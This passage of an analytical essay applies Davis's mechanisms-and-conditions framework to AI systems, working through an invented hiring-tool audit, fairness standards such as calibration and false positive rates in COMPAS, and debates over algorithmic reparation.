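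Keeping two linked entries is safer. The first records what the system encourages the detective to do, and under which conditions. The second records what the detective's action does to the man, and what he can do in return. Perception and dexterity apply to the detective as usual, but to the man only when he responds. Where a system acts without a human operator, the organisation that deployed it takes the detective's place. Similarly, in the loan case, the bank belongs in the first entry and the applicant in the second.

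*Ghost Framing Theory* (2026), which builds on a different line of affordance research, has two terms for part of this problem. It concerns founders who use generative AI to write investor pitches, and it calls the resulting affordances "transitive" because they reach a third party, the investor who evaluates the pitch. They also vary in "visibility", since the investor may not know that the founder used AI. The paper treats transitivity as a benefit to investors, who receive a well-pitched idea. That seems too generous, because fluent writing could also hide a weak business. Both terms still apply readily to decision subjects. The DNA system's effects are transitive because they reach the man who fits the description, and they may be invisible to him.

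### Agents

AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, combine these difficulties. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that drew partly on interviews, lists the parts of users' setups, which it calls "mechanisms" in a different sense from Davis's. Some companions can send unprompted messages. Some have a configured option to decline a request or not to reply. Others can act outside the conversation by making purchases, posting, editing files or sending e-mail.

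An AI companion can request or refuse something in conversation, but an analyst must distinguish these statements from the mechanisms Davis calls "request" and "refuse." A message begging the user to come back is still only a request in Davis's sense if the user can quickly turn such messages off. If the setting is hard to find, the same message puts more pressure on the user.

The option to decline also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a refusal. *A Life of Its Own* counts a refusal as this kind only when someone has explicitly configured it, not when it is the model's ordinary behaviour. Davis and Chouinard traced refusals to designers and programmers, but a user who gives a companion permission to turn her down has done part of the design herself. The company still decided which options to offer and how the model behaves when none are set.

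When a companion sends an e-mail or posts in public, it also reaches people who never chose to deal with it. The recipient of an e-mail may not know that an agent wrote it and has no access to the agent's settings. An analysis that covered only the companion's owner would leave out the recipient, just as an analysis of the loan software that covered only the bank's staff would leave out the applicant.

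## Using the framework to audit and redesign AI systems

Analysts have to find out which features a design has and who encounters them before they can label each feature for each person. Davis therefore pairs her framework with methods from other researchers. Kozlowska, a sociologist who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, describes three of these methods in her summary of Davis's book.

The walkthrough method comes from the media scholars Ben Light, Jean Burgess and Stefanie Duguay. A researcher goes through an app as a user would, from registration through everyday use to closing the account, and notes what kind of user and surroundings the app seems designed for. This produces a list of features in the order people meet them. Analysts can easily forget the last step, but an app that lets people join online in a minute and requires a phone call to quit discourages them from leaving.

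Media scholar André Brock's critical technocultural discourse analysis examines both a technology and how people talk about it. The analyst compares the designers' perspective with those of different user groups, especially groups that designers tend to overlook. This helps the analyst assess Davis's three conditions, because they can't tell from a screen alone whether people know about a function or feel entitled to use it.

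Values reflection means identifying the values built into a design, including ones its designers never noticed, and comparing them with the values of users and the wider society. A scheduling app for couriers might be built on the assumption that good workers reply quickly. A courier who looks after a parent might care more about advance notice, and so find the app a burden even though a colleague finds it convenient.

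These methods suit technologies that people can open and look at. A person affected by an AI system's decision may never see a screen, and walking through the interface does not reveal how the model calculates a score. Kozlowska argues that the framework can still save developers time overall by streamlining planning and evaluation, but she gives no measurements.

Davis advises makers to state what their system will encourage and to whom it will refuse those benefits. This works best when the statement is specific enough to check. A critic can test the statement "Our tool encourages people without degrees to apply, but refuses people who can't record a video", but not "our tool is inclusive". Davis also told Laddapong that ordinary people can use the framework's vocabulary to show "unambiguously" what harm a technology does and to whom. That claim is too strong because nobody has tested whether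 separate analysts choose the same labels.

### Choices hidden in the data

Some decisions about whom a system serves are made before anyone trains a model. Analysts preprocess data between collecting and modelling it, for example by deleting incomplete rows or filling in missing values. These choices often remain hidden in code. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022), which Davis co-wrote, proposed a way to show them to readers who don't program.

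A Smallset is a selection of about 5 to 15 rows from a dataset. The researchers' software draws these rows at successive stages of preprocessing, using colours to show which data the analyst added, deleted, edited or left alone. The analyst writes a caption for each stage, which should at least describe the change and can also explain it. In Davis's terms, the software requests a reason but doesn't demand one, so a hurried analyst can write only "removed incomplete rows".

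Lucchesi and colleagues cite research on political texts in which small, reasonable changes in preparation led to very different interpretations. But in another experiment, three people cleaned recordings of brain activity in different ways and the results stayed stable. In one of the paper's case studies, which used American survey data, choices about filtering and thresholds affected how fair the models were to different groups.

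A few rows can't show how many people a deletion removed, or from which groups. An auditor would need those counts as well.

### A constructed hiring example

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Its hiring tool has applicants record video answers to questions within a time limit, scores the recordings and passes some applicants on to a recruiter. All the figures are invented.

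| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished the video | 1,000 | 800 |
| Passed | 300 | 240 |
| Pass rate among those scored | 30% | 30% |
| Pass rate among all applicants | 30% | 24% |

If the employer deletes unfinished applications before checking for bias, the two groups look equal, but a statistical audit that counts all applicants reveals the gap without using affordance theory. If the other 200 people in group B had finished their applications and passed at the same rate, 60 more would have reached the recruiter.

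Even an audit that uses the right denominator might not flag the tool. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment testing, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is exactly 80%, so the tool passes, although chance would rarely produce a gap this large with so many applicants.

The audit also doesn't explain why the groups diverge at the video step, which demands a recording from everyone and so refuses anyone who can't provide one. Each of Davis's conditions suggests a possible cause and a different remedy. The problem may be perception if the tool offers extra time but mentions it only on a help page, and the employer could then move the offer to the first screen. If the problem is dexterity, perhaps because some applicants have a speech impairment and can't finish before the timer runs out,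 the employer could drop the timer or accept written answers. The problem would be cultural and institutional legitimacy if the employer grants extra time only to people with a doctor's letter, and it could then grant the time to anyone who asks.

The figures can't show which explanation is right. The employer would have to ask the people who dropped out. Some might have accepted other jobs, in which case the video step didn't refuse them anything. After changing the step, the employer could count again to see whether more of group B finished.

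All these remedies make sense only if the video step is worth keeping. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that many such tools work. He describes how journalists tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, and found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. As far as he knows, vendors have let outsiders audit these products for bias but never for validity (whether the scores predict job performance). If the scores are arbitrary, helping 200 more people finish the video only gives them arbitrary scores too, and the employer would do better to drop the step.

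### Three standards of fairness

After removing an obstacle, the employer still has to decide what result it wants. It might want equal pass rates, scores that mean the same thing for both groups, or more hires from a group that employers have long excluded. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue for an aim like the last one. They criticise three standards from fair machine learning, the field that tries to reduce discrimination by making models meet mathematical criteria for fairness.

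Anti-classification requires a model to ignore protected attributes such as race and gender, along with proxies for them. *Algorithmic Reparation* gives the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The tool left out gender but learned from ten years of the company's employment data, in which men were the majority. It marked applicants down for proxies such as a degree from a women's college. Amazon tried to correct this, but the system kept finding new proxies, and the company eventually retired it.

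Classification parity requires some measure of a model's decisions or errors to be equal across groups. One version, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that receives a given decision. Another compares false positive rates. For a tool that predicts reoffending, the false positive rate is the share of people flagged as high-risk among those who do not go on to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a widely used tool of this kind, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones.

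Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool as calibrated because the Black and white defendants it rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

A tool can satisfy calibration and fail on error rates at the same time. In this invented example, half of group X reoffends, compared with 30% of group Y:

| | Group X | Group Y |
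| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Not flagged | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |

In both groups, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending and an unflagged person has a 20% chance. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group X are about four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

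Davis and colleagues object to Northpointe's defence partly because the tool's errors still fall unevenly across groups. This is a weak technical objection, since a calibrated but imperfect tool will generally make uneven errors when the groups' recorded rates differ. Their social objection is stronger. Heavier policing of Black communities inflates the recorded difference between groups, and imprisonment can itself lead to further offences, so a tool can match the records perfectly and still perpetuate the injustice behind them.

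### Algorithmic reparation

Davis and colleagues trace the failings of all three standards to what they call "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society is basically meritocratic, so unfairness comes from biased individuals and imperfect statistics. They argue that removing bias would not make competition fair, because people start from unequal positions and a system that treats everyone alike carries that inequality forward.

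This criticism fits anti-classification well but demographic parity less well, since an employer might insist on equal pass rates because it thinks past discrimination has distorted applicants' records.

Davis and colleagues propose an alternative, algorithmic reparation, which holds that algorithms should help redress structural inequality. It draws on Intersectionality, an approach rooted in legal scholarship that studies how disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine. Reparation in law usually requires an identifiable culprit and victim. Davis and colleagues drop that requirement because the harms they have in mind are spread across institutions and rarely have a single culprit.

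A reparative version of Amazon's tool would take gender into account instead of hiding it. It could raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores based on stereotypical signs of white masculinity. It would also adjust for combinations of gender with race, age and disability. If this proved unworkable, Davis and colleagues would have employers stop using machine learning to make hiring decisions. For criminal justice, they suggest requiring a higher score before a tool labels a Black defendant high-risk, making bail and parole easier to obtain, and adjusting the statistics for over-policing.

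*Algorithmic Reparation* also proposes that archivists, who have long experience with questions of consent and inclusion, help select and audit training data, and that people affected by a system help design it. The paper points to the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group whose audits of facial recognition led several companies to improve their accuracy for dark-skinned women. The group also campaigned against any police use of the technology, since a more accurate tool can still be one that the police should not have.

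These examples illustrate the proposal, but Davis and colleagues report no results from a reparative hiring or sentencing tool, so its effects on applicants, defendants and the public remain unknown.

Davis and Apryl Williams, who studies digital culture at the University of Michigan, have since extended the argument in a book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (University of California Press, June 2026). Its publisher says it explains why algorithmic fairness "perpetually fails" and argues for replacing it with repair and redress. Independent reviews seem scarce so far, so the objections below concern the 2021 article or the wider debate.

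### Metrics, politics and law

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, agrees with much of this criticism. In his reassessment, he concludes that the field has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions. He calls it a category error to treat fairness as a property of an algorithm, because the outcome depends on the whole organisation that uses the algorithm.

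His best example is from Kentucky, where a risk assessment tool for bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black ones, even though it was no more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, while within any one county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. In Davis's terms, the same score encouraged release more strongly in some courts than in others, and a test of the scores alone would have missed the difference. Green (2026), in *Algorithmic Realism*, likewise argues that the "ultimate test" of an algorithm is its impact in practice.

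But Narayanan would keep fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, rather than as constraints that a system must satisfy. The hiring example supports him, since the unequal pass rates gave the analyst a reason to examine the video step. He also credits public pressure from the fairness movement with partial successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap its recruitment tool and changes to Facebook's advertising system and a British police tool. "Perpetually fails" therefore looks like an overstatement.

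Narayanan differs more sharply from Davis over who should decide how far a correction goes. In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he doesn't think scholars can settle how much of America's past injustice a delivery service should repair. He would leave that to democratic politics, and warns that the public will fiercely resist corrections it dislikes, however good the philosophical case for them.

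Davis and colleagues expect resistance too, and cite the backlash against affirmative action. They call for democratic oversight but do not explain how the public would decide the size of a boost for women applicants, or what should happen if voters wanted none.

The law is a more immediate obstacle. Reparative systems must have data on protected attributes and act on it, and *Algorithmic Reparation* acknowledges that laws on employment, lending, admissions and sentencing can forbid one or both. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The proposed boost in Amazon's tool would probably break that rule. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Davis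 and colleagues respond that lawmakers should rethink discrimination policies that ignore identity.

Some redesigns, such as dropping the timer for every applicant, avoid this difficulty because they don't change anyone's score based on their group. The employer still needs group data to find the gap and check whether it has closed.

### Rival meanings of reparation

People who accept the goal of reparation can still disagree about what it requires. In *Redress and worldmaking*, an article about housing justice, Zhang (2023) finds a reparative approach more compelling than fairness-based ones but notes that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means. The two approaches named in her title are redress, which makes up for a past wrong, and worldmaking, which tries to build a more just social order.

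Redress and worldmaking could lead a mortgage lender in different directions. A lender that wanted to provide redress would try to identify families whom earlier lenders had shut out, and offer them better terms. A lender that took up worldmaking might instead question why secure housing depends on a credit score at all, which improving the scoring model wouldn't address. In *Computational reparations as generative justice*, Eglash, Robinson and colleagues (2024) offer a further meaning of reparations. They trace the word to Latin roots that together mean "to make generative once again", and apply it to labour and ecological damage as well as social harm.

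*Algorithmic Reparation* combines the first two meanings, describing reparation as both looking back at historical wrongs and improving people's future opportunities. These aims often coincide, but a lender with limited money may have to choose between the families with the strongest historical claim and those in the greatest need now. The article favours allocating resources by need, but it also ties need to historical disadvantage, so it does not settle which families should come first.

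### Describing a refusal and judging it

The mechanisms and conditions framework can't settle these disputes, because it describes what a design does to people but not whether that is just. Many refusals are desirable. A hospital's hiring system should refuse to put forward a surgeon without a medical licence, yet the framework classes this as the same mechanism as a video step that shuts out people with speech impairments.

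Davis acknowledges that the framework doesn't supply the judgement by itself. She told Laddapong that her premise about values in design "overlays" the framework with a critical lens. An analyst who adopts that lens still needs a moral argument to show that a particular inequality is wrong and to establish what anyone owes the people it harms.

The employer in the hiring example could accept every label in the analysis and still have several defensible options. If it wanted only to give everyone a fair chance to compete, it could fix the video step and accept the resulting pass rates. If it wanted demographic parity, it would have to keep making changes until the groups' pass rates matched. A reparative employer might go further and favour group B if past discrimination had kept its members out of the company. An auditor who calls the video step unjust should therefore name the aim behind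 that judgement, so that the employer can dispute the aim without disputing the facts.
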